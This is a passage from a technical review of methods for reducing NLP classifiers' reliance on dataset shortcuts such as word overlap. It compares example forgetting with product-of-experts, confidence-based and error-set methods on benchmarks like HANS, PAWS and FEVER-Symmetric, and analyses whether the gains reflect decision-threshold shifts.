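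The 2021 paper leaves out two stronger competitors that Utama and colleagues also tested. They report accuracy separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases, and the overall scores follow from the share of each in the test sets:

| Method | PAWS-QQP paraphrases | PAWS-QQP non-paraphrases | PAWS-QQP overall | QQP overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.9 | 9.8 | 34 | 91 |
| Confidence regularization | 91.0 | 19.8 | 40 | 89 |
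| Product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 | 56 | 89 |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 | 57 | 87 |

The product of experts scored about seven points higher than forgetting on PAWS-QQP, with about the same loss on QQP. The lead is probably real, but it is not certain because forgetting's scores had a spread of 5.2. Knowing the bias in advance seems to have helped here.

The separate scores also show that the product of experts did more than change how often BERT answers "not a paraphrase". BERT gave that answer for about 50% of the non-paraphrases but only 29% of the paraphrases. Giving it equally often but at random would score about 47%, nine points below the product of experts. The same breakdown for forgetting would show how much of its 14-point gain comes from telling the pairs apart better.

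Even 57% is low compared with the results of training directly on PAWS examples. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data and tested on 10,000 others. Ordinary BERT then reached 71.6% and confidence regularization 77.1%. When the bias is known and someone can write exceptions to it, adding a few thousand of them to the training data helps more than any of these methods.

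### Comparison on fact verification

Schuster and colleagues also proposed a way to reweight FEVER's training data. It finds phrases in the claims that predict a label and chooses weights that weaken that link. In the table, all methods except forgetting use a bias named in advance, and the figures for those methods come from experiments by Utama and colleagues.

| Method | FEVER | Symmetric, first version | Symmetric, later version |
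|---|---|---|---|
| Forgettable set, bag of words | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 61.0 ± 1.4 | 67.0 ± 1.5 |
| Forgettable set, bi-LSTM | 86.5 ± 0.4 | 61.7 ± 1.2 | 66.6 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by phrases | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |

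On the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, the averages of all six methods are within 1.3 points of each other, about the size of the spreads. On the later version, the top four are within a point of each other. The methods differ more on FEVER itself, where the bag-of-words set gave the best result and the product of experts scored 2.5 points below ordinary BERT.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, which the 2021 paper cites only for entailment, reports a much higher score. Its product of experts raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3%, and on FEVER slightly, from 86.0% to 86.5%. The bias model receives only the claim, as in the version that Utama and colleagues tested, but it trains alongside the main model instead of beforehand. The starting score suggests that this is the first version of the test set, on which forgetting reached at most 61.7%. The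 9.8-point gain is more than twice the best gain from forgetting, so on this task too, a method aimed at the known bias got the best result.

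## Do the gains come from the minority examples?

The usual explanation for the gains is that a forgettable set is rich in minority examples, so the main model learns exceptions in the second round that it missed in the first. Rajaee and colleagues tested this in 2022 by repeating the second round without the minority examples. Yaghoobzadeh was a coauthor, so the replication was not independent, but its result went against the explanation favored in the original paper.

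### The gain on HANS, split by label

The replication used a bag-of-words tracking model, a forgettable set of about 66,000 MNLI pairs, and the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds. WANLI is another entailment dataset. The language model GPT-3 wrote its pairs, and crowd workers filtered them.

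| | MNLI | HANS | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2 | 63.9 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 56.9 |
| BERT, after second round | 82.7 | 73.8 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 48.2 | 59.7 |
| RoBERTa, after second round | 85.6 | 78.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 | 62.0 |

After the second round, BERT got about 4,000 more of the 15,000 non-entailments right and about 1,000 more of the 15,000 entailments wrong. RoBERTa's loss on entailments was almost half as large as its gain on non-entailments, a higher ratio than BERT's.

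The improvement on WANLI is small. In the same experiments, a product of experts with a very small bias model raised BERT's HANS score only to 66.9% but its WANLI score to 71.6%. The second round of training on forgettable pairs seems to help much more with HANS than with entailment in general.

### Leaving minority examples out of the second round

Rajaee and colleagues then deleted one group of pairs at a time from the forgettable set and repeated the second round. One group is the 782 non-entailments with complete overlap, which are the pairs most like those in HANS. A wider group contains all non-entailments with at least 80% overlap. The other two groups are entailments with little or no overlap, which also go against the pattern. The table shows the resulting accuracy on HANS.

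| Pairs deleted | Number | BERT, all | BERT, entailments | BERT, non-entailments | RoBERTa, all | RoBERTa, entailments | RoBERTa, non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.8 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 78.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Non-entailments, full overlap | 782 | 71.7 | 93.2 | 50.3 | 79.1 | 92.1 | 66.1 |
| Non-entailments, overlap 80% or more | 6,350 | 72.3 | 93.5 | 51.1 | 78.4 | 95.9 | 60.8 |
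| Entailments, overlap 20% or less | 1,801 | 73.7 | 91.9 | 55.4 | 79.3 | 89.8 | 68.7 |
| Entailments, no overlap | 482 | 73.8 | 92.1 | 55.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 | 69.5 |

BERT's gain on HANS was 9.9 points with the full set, 7.8 without the 782 pairs and 8.4 without the 6,350. RoBERTa's gains in the same three cases were 5.6, 5.8 and 5.1 points. Deleting low-overlap entailments made almost no difference, and no deletion changed either model's WANLI score by more than half a point. The paper concludes that the method's gains do not come from minority examples.

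I would put it less strongly, because the changes within each label are larger. Without the 6,350 pairs, RoBERTa lost about two fifths of its gain on non-entailments, and its overall score held up only because it got more entailments right. So these pairs affect how often the model predicts "entailment", but part of the effect could come from the label balance. If the 66,000 pairs were split equally among the three labels, deleting 6,350 non-entailments would raise the share of entailments from 33% to 37%. Deleting 6,350 random non-entailments instead would control for this.

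The 782 pairs may also have a large effect for such a small group. They make up 1.2% of the set, yet BERT lost about a fifth of its gain without them. But it lost less when all 6,350 pairs, which include those 782, were left out, so three seeds are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

Most of the gain must therefore come from the other 90% of the set. Some of those pairs may contradict patterns other than overlap. The gain may also depend on what the set lacks. A bag-of-words model easily learns high-overlap entailments, so few of them end up in the forgettable set, and little in the second round reinforces the link between overlap and entailment. Deleting minority examples doesn't bring those easy entailments back. Adding some easy entailments to the set, while keeping the minority examples, would test this idea.

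### Why this doesn't contradict the earlier removal test

When Tu and colleagues deleted high-overlap non-entailments from the whole training set, HANS accuracy fell to about chance. In the 2022 test, the main model had already trained on every deleted pair three times in its first round. Its training data also still included the many high-overlap non-entailments that never entered the forgettable set. Tu's largest deletion covered about 25,000 pairs, four times as many as the largest deletion in the 2022 test.

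The two results are therefore compatible. A model may need minority examples to learn that word order matters, but not need to see them again in the second round. Rajaee and colleagues say their result raises the question of how models extrapolate to patterns unseen in training, but the first round included those patterns.

Deleting the same pairs from the first round, the second round, both or neither would show when the model needs them. If HANS accuracy fell to chance only when the pairs were missing from both rounds, the model could learn the exceptions in either round. If accuracy also fell when they were missing from the first round alone, the second round would depend on what the model had learned in the first.

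MNLI's high-overlap pairs are also a poor match for HANS. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) found that BERT's accuracy on non-entailments was 82.5% for held-out MNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap, but 12.9% for HANS. Many HANS pairs depend on the passive voice or on words such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI. Training again on MNLI's high-overlap pairs may therefore teach a model little of what it needs for HANS.

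### A shift in the decision threshold

A model can become more accurate on HANS without getting better at telling entailments from non-entailments. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability of entailment to a pair that is an entailment and 95% to a pair that isn't. With the usual threshold of 50%, it answers "entailment" for both, although a threshold of 97% would separate them. If training then lowers the log-odds of entailment by 3.77 for every pair, the probabilities fall to about 70% and 30%. The model now answers correctly for both pairs, but it still ranks them in the same order.

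Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found a similar result when they plotted HANS accuracy against the threshold. Ordinary BERT could tell the two kinds of pair apart, but only with a very high threshold. After the second round, the best threshold was 0.5. They present this as better calibration, and it suggests that much of the gain comes from shifting BERT's scores relative to a fixed threshold.

The accuracies in the replication allow a rough check. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the tendency to give one answer. If the model's scores for each kind follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two curves is

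*d′* = *z*(accuracy on entailments) + *z*(accuracy on non-entailments),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both accuracies but leaves *d′* the same.

| | *d′* before second round | *d′* after | HANS accuracy before, with best threshold | Actual HANS accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.63 | 1.54 | 79% | 73.8% |
| RoBERTa | 2.13 | 1.70 | 86% | 78.9% |

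By this estimate, neither model got better at separating the pairs, and RoBERTa got worse. Choosing a better threshold for the ordinary models would have helped more than the second round did.

The estimate is crude, because HANS pairs come from 30 templates and their scores probably form clusters. It also implies that BERT would still benefit from a higher threshold after the second round, which doesn't fit the original plot. *d′* is also very sensitive when accuracy is close to 100%. If ordinary BERT's accuracy on entailments were 97.3%, which is within the spread between seeds, its *d′* would be 1.38, and the second round would appear to have raised *d′*. So the figures fit a pure threshold shift but don't rule out that BERT also got somewhat better at reading the sentences.

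Another experiment by Rajaee and colleagues shows that the balance between entailment and non-entailment answers can shift a lot with little change in overall accuracy. They gave BERT the entailment task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Before fine-tuning, it got 57.5% of HANS entailments and 53.1% of non-entailments right. After fine-tuning on 64 examples per label, it got 99.4% and 1.1% right. When the 64 examples were balanced for overlap, it got 69.8% and 35.1% right. The two training sets thus produced a 34-point difference in accuracy on non-entailments, but a difference of only about two points overall (50.3% and 52.4%).

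### What happened on ordinary test pairs

If the second round taught BERT to rely less on overlap and more on meaning, it should help with both high-overlap and low-overlap minority examples. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues split the MNLI test pairs at the average overlap, where overlap is the number of words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

| MNLI test pairs | Ordinary BERT | After bag-of-words set | After bi-LSTM set |
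|---|---|---|---|
| Entailments, high overlap | 89.9 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| Entailments, low overlap | 76.0 | 73.4 | 72.4 |
| Non-entailments, high overlap | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| Non-entailments, low overlap | 84.6 | 85.0 | 84.8 |

They read the drop on high-overlap entailments and the rise on high-overlap non-entailments as support for the minority explanation. But the drop is about 3.4 times as large as the rise with the bag-of-words set and 2.5 times as large with the bi-LSTM set. Results on low-overlap entailments, which are also minority examples, got worse. A general shift away from answering "entailment" would lower the scores in both entailment rows and raise them in both non-entailment rows, as happened here.

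The shift is not completely uniform. With the bag-of-words set, accuracy on entailments fell by 4.8 points at high overlap and by 2.6 at low overlap, so BERT may also have come to rely somewhat less on overlap. The non-entailment figures could understate the shift, because confusing "neutral" with "contradiction" appears to count as an error, and a shift away from "entailment" would not correct those mistakes.

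QQP avoids that problem because it has only two labels, and it shows the same pattern. With the bag-of-words set, accuracy on high-overlap paraphrases fell from 90.8% to 87.2%, while accuracy on high-overlap non-paraphrases rose only from 85.6% to 86.4%. Accuracy on low-overlap paraphrases also fell, by 1.5 points.

### How to separate a threshold shift from better reading

HANS accuracy alone isn't enough to answer the question, because every HANS pair has complete overlap. If a model learns to give overlap less weight, its entailment scores fall by roughly the same amount on every HANS pair. The same happens if it becomes less likely to answer "entailment" in general. Relying less on overlap is a real improvement, but it isn't the same as learning to use word order.

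A better measure is the AUC for ranking entailments above non-entailments, which does not depend on the threshold. If the AUC is the same before and after the second round, the model has not become better at distinguishing the pairs. Calculating it separately for each HANS template would show whether the model has learned to handle particular constructions, such as the passive.

Averaging the change in entailment scores at each level of overlap on MNLI would distinguish the two kinds of shift. A general shift should lower the scores by about the same amount at every level of overlap, while less reliance on overlap should lower them mainly where overlap is high.

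A control that needs little compute would be to freeze BERT after the first round and train only three numbers on the forgettable set, one added to the score for each label. This can change how often the model gives each answer but not how BERT processes a sentence. If it reproduced most of the gain on HANS, updating the rest of the model in the second round would be contributing little. Another baseline would be to choose the best threshold for ordinary BERT on half of HANS and test it on the other half, although that requires knowing the bias.

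### Training on forgettable examples alone

If forgettable examples contained most of what a model needs to learn, training on them alone should work well. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compared each forgettable set with random MNLI pairs of the same number:

| Training pairs | Number | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's forgettable set | 17,748 | 49.6 | 37.9 |
| Random | 17,748 | 74.7 | 50.8 |
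| Bi-LSTM's forgettable set | 46,740 | 66.7 | 54.0 |
| Random | 46,740 | 78.8 | 51.3 |
| Bag-of-words forgettable set | 63,390 | 68.2 | 55.4 |
| Random | 63,390 | 79.9 | 51.8 |
| All of MNLI | 392,702 | 84.5 | 63.1 |

The two figures in the first row may be swapped. The text of the 2021 paper gives 37.9% as the accuracy on MNLI, and the 2019 preprint reports 38.9% on MNLI and 48.8% on HANS for the same kind of experiment. If the figures are swapped, BERT was close to guessing on both datasets. Either way, it did far worse on MNLI than with random pairs.

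This is the opposite of what Toneva and colleagues found on images, where a network did better with forgettable examples than with the same number of random ones. Part of the difference comes from how much data was removed. About 31% of CIFAR-10 images were unforgettable, so a network trained without them still had more than two thirds of the data. For the bag-of-words model, 74% of MNLI pairs were unforgettable, and balancing the labels removed more, which left the text models with much less data and without most of the task's ordinary examples.

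One experiment suggests that ordinary examples matter for HANS too. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) deleted the high-overlap entailments from MNLI, along with the contradictions whose hypothesis contains a negation. BERT trained on the rest scored 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS, compared with 84.9% and 62.4% when trained on the full data. Removing the examples that support a shortcut did not make BERT robust. It may have learned the reverse shortcut, since most of the remaining high-overlap pairs were non-entailments.

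Training on the small models' sets alone gave slightly higher HANS scores than training on random pairs. But these scores, 54.0% and 55.4%, are well below the 63.1% from training on all the data, and further below the roughly 70% from training on all the data and then on the forgettable set. Most of the ability to handle HANS must therefore come from the first round of training, which fits the idea that the second round mainly changes how the model uses what it has already learned.

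### Does the bias remain inside the model?

A model could give less biased answers because it no longer represents the spurious feature, or because it still represents the feature but relies on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, investigated which explanation holds for several methods that use a bias model, including product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularization. They did not test example forgetting.

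The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that receives only the main model's internal vector for a sentence pair, to predict whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Half the pairs had this property, so recording the answers without the vector takes one bit per pair. The researchers trained the probe on growing portions of the data and measured how many bits it saved. A compression score of 4 means that the answers take a quarter of a bit each, and a higher score means that overlap is easier to extract from the vector.

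On MNLI, the compression score for overlap was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. Every debiasing method made overlap easier to extract but also improved accuracy on the relevant HANS non-entailments. Strengthening debiased focal loss raised the score further. However, the correlation between robustness and ease of extraction across the eight models was only 0.36 for overlap, which is weak evidence that the two rise together.

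The probes also give little evidence that the models became better at grammar. Mendelson and Belinkov used nine other probes for properties such as verb tense and whether the subject is plural. Compression scores were usually slightly higher after debiasing than after ordinary fine-tuning (2.52 against 2.38 for tense, for example), but most differences were within the variation between runs.

Joshi and colleagues explain why word overlap should remain. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis breaks the entailment. Even a perfect reader has to notice which words the sentences share, so overlap is often necessary for entailment but not sufficient. They contrast overlap with two exclamation marks, a cue irrelevant to the task, which they added to some MNLI hypotheses, mostly ones labeled neutral.

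They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which neither overlap nor exclamation marks predicted the label, then removed each cue from the model's internal vectors step by step. Accuracy on minority examples dropped sharply once they had largely removed overlap, but removing the exclamation marks had no significant effect. In a separate test, balancing the training data lowered the compression score for exclamation marks from 47.6 to 10.2 but left the score for overlap almost unchanged, going from 3.5 to 3.6. Finding overlap inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the model still misuses it.

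Later methods have tried to improve robustness without making the bias easier to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that its method made overlap harder to extract on MNLI, while all the other debiasing methods it tested made several biases easier to extract. Korakakis and colleagues blend the internal vector of each majority example with that of a minority example that has the same label. This raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 75.6%, while the compression score for overlap went from 2.9 to 2.7, a change within the error bars. A large gain on HANS therefore doesn't require overlap to become easier or harder to extract. Probing a model trained with forgettable examples would show whether overlap can still be extracted, but finding out whether the model reads the sentences better would require testing its answers.

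## How does forgetting compare with other signals that need no bias labels?

A forgettable set is largely a list of a weak model's mistakes, so other records of those mistakes might find minority examples just as well. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several other signals that need no bias labels. These signals are based on a model's loss, its errors, its confidence or how it arranges examples internally, and their results are used in different ways.

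### Final loss

The simplest alternative is to train a model, rank the training examples by their final loss and keep those with the highest. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried ranking by loss on entailment, taking the pairs for the second round of training from several ranges of the ranking. Forgettable pairs gave better accuracy than pairs chosen by loss on both MNLI and HANS.

Forgettable sets and high-loss sets overlap because never-learned examples have the highest losses. But selecting examples by loss requires choosing a loss threshold or a number of examples, and finding the best value would require the challenge set. A forgettable set avoids this choice because membership depends only on whether the model's answers were right or wrong.

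The comparison with ranked losses is weaker evidence for forgetting than it looks, because it does not include a simpler alternative, which is to list the examples the tracking model gets wrong at the last check. Like forgetting, that list needs no cutoff.

### The errors of a model stopped early

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a method on such a list of errors:

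1. Train an ordinary model for *T* epochs, stopping before it has fitted the exceptions.
2. Collect the error set: every training example that this model gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, repeating each example in the error set λ times per epoch.

Early stopping replaces the small tracking model used in the forgetting method. The new model also trains on the difficult examples mixed in with all the others, instead of in a separate round at the end. The researchers chose *T* and λ using a validation set with group labels. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when *T* was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

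Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 67.9% to 72.6% on MNLI, where the spurious feature was negation. It rose from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments, online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 to 7.6 points on all four datasets. Group distributionally robust optimization, which needs a group label for every training example, had higher worst-group accuracy on all four, including 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MNLI.

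The gain on MNLI may be small partly because few of the errors came from the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word. The error set contained 67.1% of this group, but the group made up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. The error set therefore held about 30% of all training pairs, slightly more than the bag-of-words model's full forgettable set (26%). So both methods collect large sets in which any one kind of minority example is rare.

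On Waterbirds, the error set was much more concentrated. It contained 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training data. These made up 19.1% of the set, which implies a total of about 257 images. Based on the rates that Liu and colleagues give for the other groups, about 69 of the images were landbirds on water and about 136 were waterbirds on water, so more than half of the set showed birds on the background that matches their type.

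As the deletion tests showed for forgettable sets, the benefit of an error set does not come only from its minority examples. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water, which are majority examples, from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. They suggest that these images got into the set because waterbirds of any kind are rare, making up 23% of the training data. Repeating them corrects an imbalance between the labels, which Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues handled separately by discarding examples.

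In another test, the researchers replaced each image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy dropped by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. They concluded that the exact images don't matter as long as the mix of groups stays the same. If that were also true of forgettable examples, the training record would be useful only for getting the proportions of each group right.

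However, the swap hardly tests waterbirds on land, the group that matters most. The error set already contained seven out of eight of them, so most of their random replacements would have been in the error set anyway. The swap made a bigger difference for landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, of which the error set contained about 37% and 13%, respectively. Swapping forgettable MNLI pairs for others with the same label and a similar overlap would be a more demanding test, because the forgettable set contains a small share of most groups.

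Liu and colleagues also tried updating the error set while the final model was training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, 72.1% with updates every 20, and 77.1% with updates every 10. At least on Waterbirds, it is better to find the difficult examples once and keep the list fixed, as the forgetting method does.

### A partner trained to be biased

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) instead update their signal at every step. They train two networks side by side, pushing one towards the shortcut and focusing the other, the main network, on the examples the first gets wrong.

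Multiplying each example's usual gradient by *p* to the power *q* makes the partner model biased, where *p* is the probability the partner assigns to the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. With *q* = 0.7, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while an example with *p* = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The partner therefore keeps improving on the examples it already predicts well, which early in training are mostly the ones that fit the shortcut.

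The main network weights each example by

*W* = partner's loss / (partner's loss + main network's loss).

If the partner assigns 90% probability to the correct label on a majority example and the main network assigns 60%, their losses are 0.11 and 0.51, so the example's weight is 0.17. If the partner assigns 10% to the correct label on a minority example and the main network assigns 40%, the losses are 2.30 and 0.92, so the weight is 0.72.

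An example that is equally hard for both networks gets a weight of 0.5. This may be an advantage over a forgettable set, which includes many examples that are hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, without distinguishing them from minority examples.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own color. When 99.5% of the training images followed this pattern, the method raised accuracy on test images with colors unrelated to the digit from 35.3% to 63.4%. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own type of image damage, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 31.7%. The method did better on both datasets than group distributionally robust optimization, which uses bias labels and reached 59.7% and 29.3%.

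Learning from Failure had lower worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice when Liu and colleagues compared them in 2021. It scored 78.0% against 86.7% on Waterbirds, and 70.2% against 72.6% on MNLI. Liu and colleagues suspect that Learning from Failure's training is less stable because it updates its two networks in turn.

Nam and colleagues also showed which biases such signals can't detect. They reversed the Colored MNIST task so that the network had to name the color, with the digit as the misleading pattern. The network classified 99.97% of the unbiased test images correctly. Color is easier to learn than the shape of a digit, so the network never relied on the digit, and the exceptions weren't especially difficult. Forgetting should miss such patterns too, but there is no need to find them because they don't hurt the network's accuracy.

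### How confident the weak model is

A forgetting record shows only whether each prediction was right or wrong. Methods that need a known bias use more information, the probability *b* that a bias model assigns to the correct label. In their paper on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues proposed self-debiasing, a way to get *b* without choosing a bias.

Their bias model is a copy of BERT that they train on only 2,000 pairs for three epochs for MNLI, and 500 pairs for four epochs for QQP. It then predicts the labels of all the remaining training pairs. Because it has never seen these pairs, it can't have memorized the exceptions among them, unlike a tracking model.

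They chose the sample size and number of epochs using two rules that need only the training data. Accuracy on the unseen pairs should be about 60% to 70%, and more than 90% of the predictions should have a confidence above 0.9. Ten bias models with different seeds were fairly consistent, scoring between 61% and 65% on MNLI's development set, although a model occasionally failed to learn anything.

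The probability *b* is then used in reweighting, a product of experts or confidence regularization, as if it came from a hand-made bias model. Because a general bias model reduces the weight of more examples than a hand-made one, the researchers also tried annealing, which gradually softens the bias model's predictions during training. They raise its probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8, then rescale them to sum to 1.

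On entailment, reweighting gained 7.1 points on HANS and lost 3.1 on MNLI, a product of experts gained 7.0 and lost 3.8, and confidence regularization gained 6.2 and lost 0.6. The forgetting method gained 7.6 and lost 1.3, so it did slightly better than the first two, but confidence regularization again lost the least accuracy on MNLI. On FEVER-Symmetric, the other methods' gains of 2.1 to 3.0 points are similar to those from forgetting.

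On PAWS-QQP, self-debiasing improved accuracy more than forgetting did, but it also lost more accuracy on QQP. Utama and colleagues report F1 scores for each label, which convert to a PAWS-QQP accuracy of about 60% for the product of experts, up from 37% for ordinary BERT. Forgetting reached 48.8%. On QQP, the product of experts lowered accuracy from 91% to about 84%, compared with 89% for forgetting. With annealing, the product of experts scored about 54% on PAWS-QQP and 86% on QQP. Which method is better here depends on how much QQP accuracy someone is willing to give up.

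Self-debiasing with confidence regularization also improved accuracy on four other entailment datasets, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found no improvement on three additional entailment test sets when they used forgettable examples from the bag-of-words model, but these were different from the four used for self-debiasing.

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) weakened the bias model in another way, by training a very small BERT, with 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI. It scored 67% on MNLI but only 0.4% on HANS non-entailments, so on HANS it answered "entailment" almost every time. They then trained BERT-base with this weak model in a product of experts.

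The product changes how long the main model keeps learning from an example. Take a task with two labels, and let *m* and *w* be the log-odds that the main model and the weak model give to the correct label. The product adds them, so the push on *m* is

1 − σ(*m* + *w*),

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose the main model already gives the correct label 95%, so that ordinary training would push it by only 0.05.

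If the weak model is undecided, *w* is 0 and the push stays at 0.05. If the weak model also gives the correct label 95%, the push falls to about 0.003, and the main model learns almost nothing more from the example. But if the weak model gives the correct label only 5%, the two log-odds cancel and the push is 0.5. The main model then has to become confident enough to outweigh the weak model's mistake. Reweighting by 1 − *b* would give just under 0.05 in this last case, about a tenth as much.

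The product of experts raised accuracy on HANS non-entailments from 26.7% to 56.4% but lowered accuracy on entailments from 98.1% to 81.1%. Overall HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding the ordinary loss to the product's loss raised MNLI accuracy to 83.3% and lowered HANS accuracy to 67.9%. The forgetting method did slightly better on both MNLI and HANS than the product of experts without the added loss.

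As with forgetting, the gain may come from a shift in the decision threshold. By the same bell-curve estimate, *d′* on HANS fell from about 1.5 to 1.0, which would mean the model got worse at separating the two kinds of pair. The estimate is rough, especially because accuracy on entailments varied by 8 points between runs.

Confidence seems to help find minority examples. Sanh and colleagues looked at 1,000 training pairs that the weak model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, the model had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. So about 86% of these pairs go against one of two known patterns. By comparison, about 12% of the bag-of-words forgettable set goes against the overlap pattern.

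The two percentages are not directly comparable, because five shared words is a loose criterion and the 1,000 pairs are only the most extreme cases. But a forgettable set gives equal weight to confident mistakes and near misses, and the near misses probably include more pairs that are just hard. Selecting confident mistakes can still pick up mislabeled pairs, though, because the weak model can be just as confident when the recorded label is wrong.

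### The mean and spread of confidence

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's correct label after every epoch of training. An example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. They also measured correctness, the share of epochs in which the model's answer was right.

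These measures divide the training data into three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous examples have high variability. A forgettable set contains both hard-to-learn and ambiguous examples, and its never-learned examples are mostly in the hard-to-learn region.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting is a coarser measure of variability. Suppose a model for a two-label task assigns the correct label probabilities of 55%, 45%, 55%, 45% and 55% in five successive epochs. The example is forgotten twice, the most possible in five checks, but the variability is only 0.05. If the probabilities are instead 99%, 51%, 99%, 51% and 99%, the example is never forgotten, but the variability is 0.24.

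Confidence and variability, the finer measures, may also be more stable between seeds than forgetting counts. On WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that test common sense, each had an average correlation of at least 0.75 between seeds. Forgetting counts were less stable than that in the short fine-tuning runs on images that Daga and Ramu studied, although the tasks and models were different.

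Separating the two regions is useful because hard-to-learn examples often have wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues changed 1% of the WinoGrande labels and trained a simple classifier to recognize the changed examples from their confidence alone. They applied it to the original data and checked 50 examples it flagged and 50 it did not. Of the flagged examples, 67% had wrong labels or were too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. Variability was much less effective than confidence at identifying the changed labels. Someone who wants difficult examples with fewer labeling errors might therefore choose them from the ambiguous region.

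The ambiguous examples also made good training data on their own. RoBERTa-large scored 90.1% on MNLI when trained on only the most ambiguous third of it, compared with 90.2% when trained on everything. On a separate set of diagnostic entailment pairs, it scored 66.9% with the ambiguous third and 65.0% with everything. These figures are the best of three seeds, so the differences are uncertain. BERT, by contrast, did far worse when trained on forgettable pairs alone.

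The amount of data probably explains part of that contrast. On WinoGrande, training on the most ambiguous 17% or less of the examples gave accuracy no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of the 17% with easy-to-learn examples made training work again. The balanced forgettable sets contained at most 16% of MNLI and presumably few easy examples, so they may have failed for the same reason.

### Signals from 2025 and 2026

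Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for minority examples in the vectors that a trained network computes for its inputs. They average these vectors for each class to get its center, and presume that an example belongs to the minority if it is closer to another class's center than to its own. If most waterbirds appear over water, for instance, the center of the waterbird class will partly represent the water, and a waterbird on land may be closer to the center of the landbirds.

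This is also a kind of error set, because it contains exactly the examples that a classifier gets wrong when it assigns each example to the nearest center. In a simplified model with a core feature of strength 1 and a spurious feature of strength *B*, Li and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups perfectly if *B*²(2*m* − 1) > 1, where *m* is the majority share. With a 95% majority, the spurious feature must be at least 1.05 times as strong as the core feature, and with a 75% majority, at least 1.41 times. They acknowledge that the method may not work for weaker biases.

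The method uses the two groups to estimate where each class's center would be without the bias. It then learns a simple rescaling that moves the vectors towards that center, and retrains only the network's last layer. These steps take between 2 and 16 seconds after ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. MNLI is the only one of these datasets that the forgetting experiments also used, and the result there is only half a point above Just Train Twice, so the newer signal has made little difference on that dataset.

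In June 2026, Fazla and Hashemi criticized using a single score for each example. The loss on a picture of a bird depends on the bird and the background. Because networks tend to learn the background first, the background dominates the loss, and a common bird on the wrong background can get a higher score than an unusual bird on the right one. Fazla and Hashemi apply this argument to any score that never falls when the loss at some training step rises, which includes final loss, average loss and several others.

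Forgetting doesn't meet this condition. An example with the record 10111 has one forgetting event, so it is forgettable. If a higher loss in the first epoch had made that answer wrong, the record would be 00111, which has no forgetting events, and the example would not be forgettable. A higher loss can therefore lower the count, so the formal argument doesn't cover forgetting.

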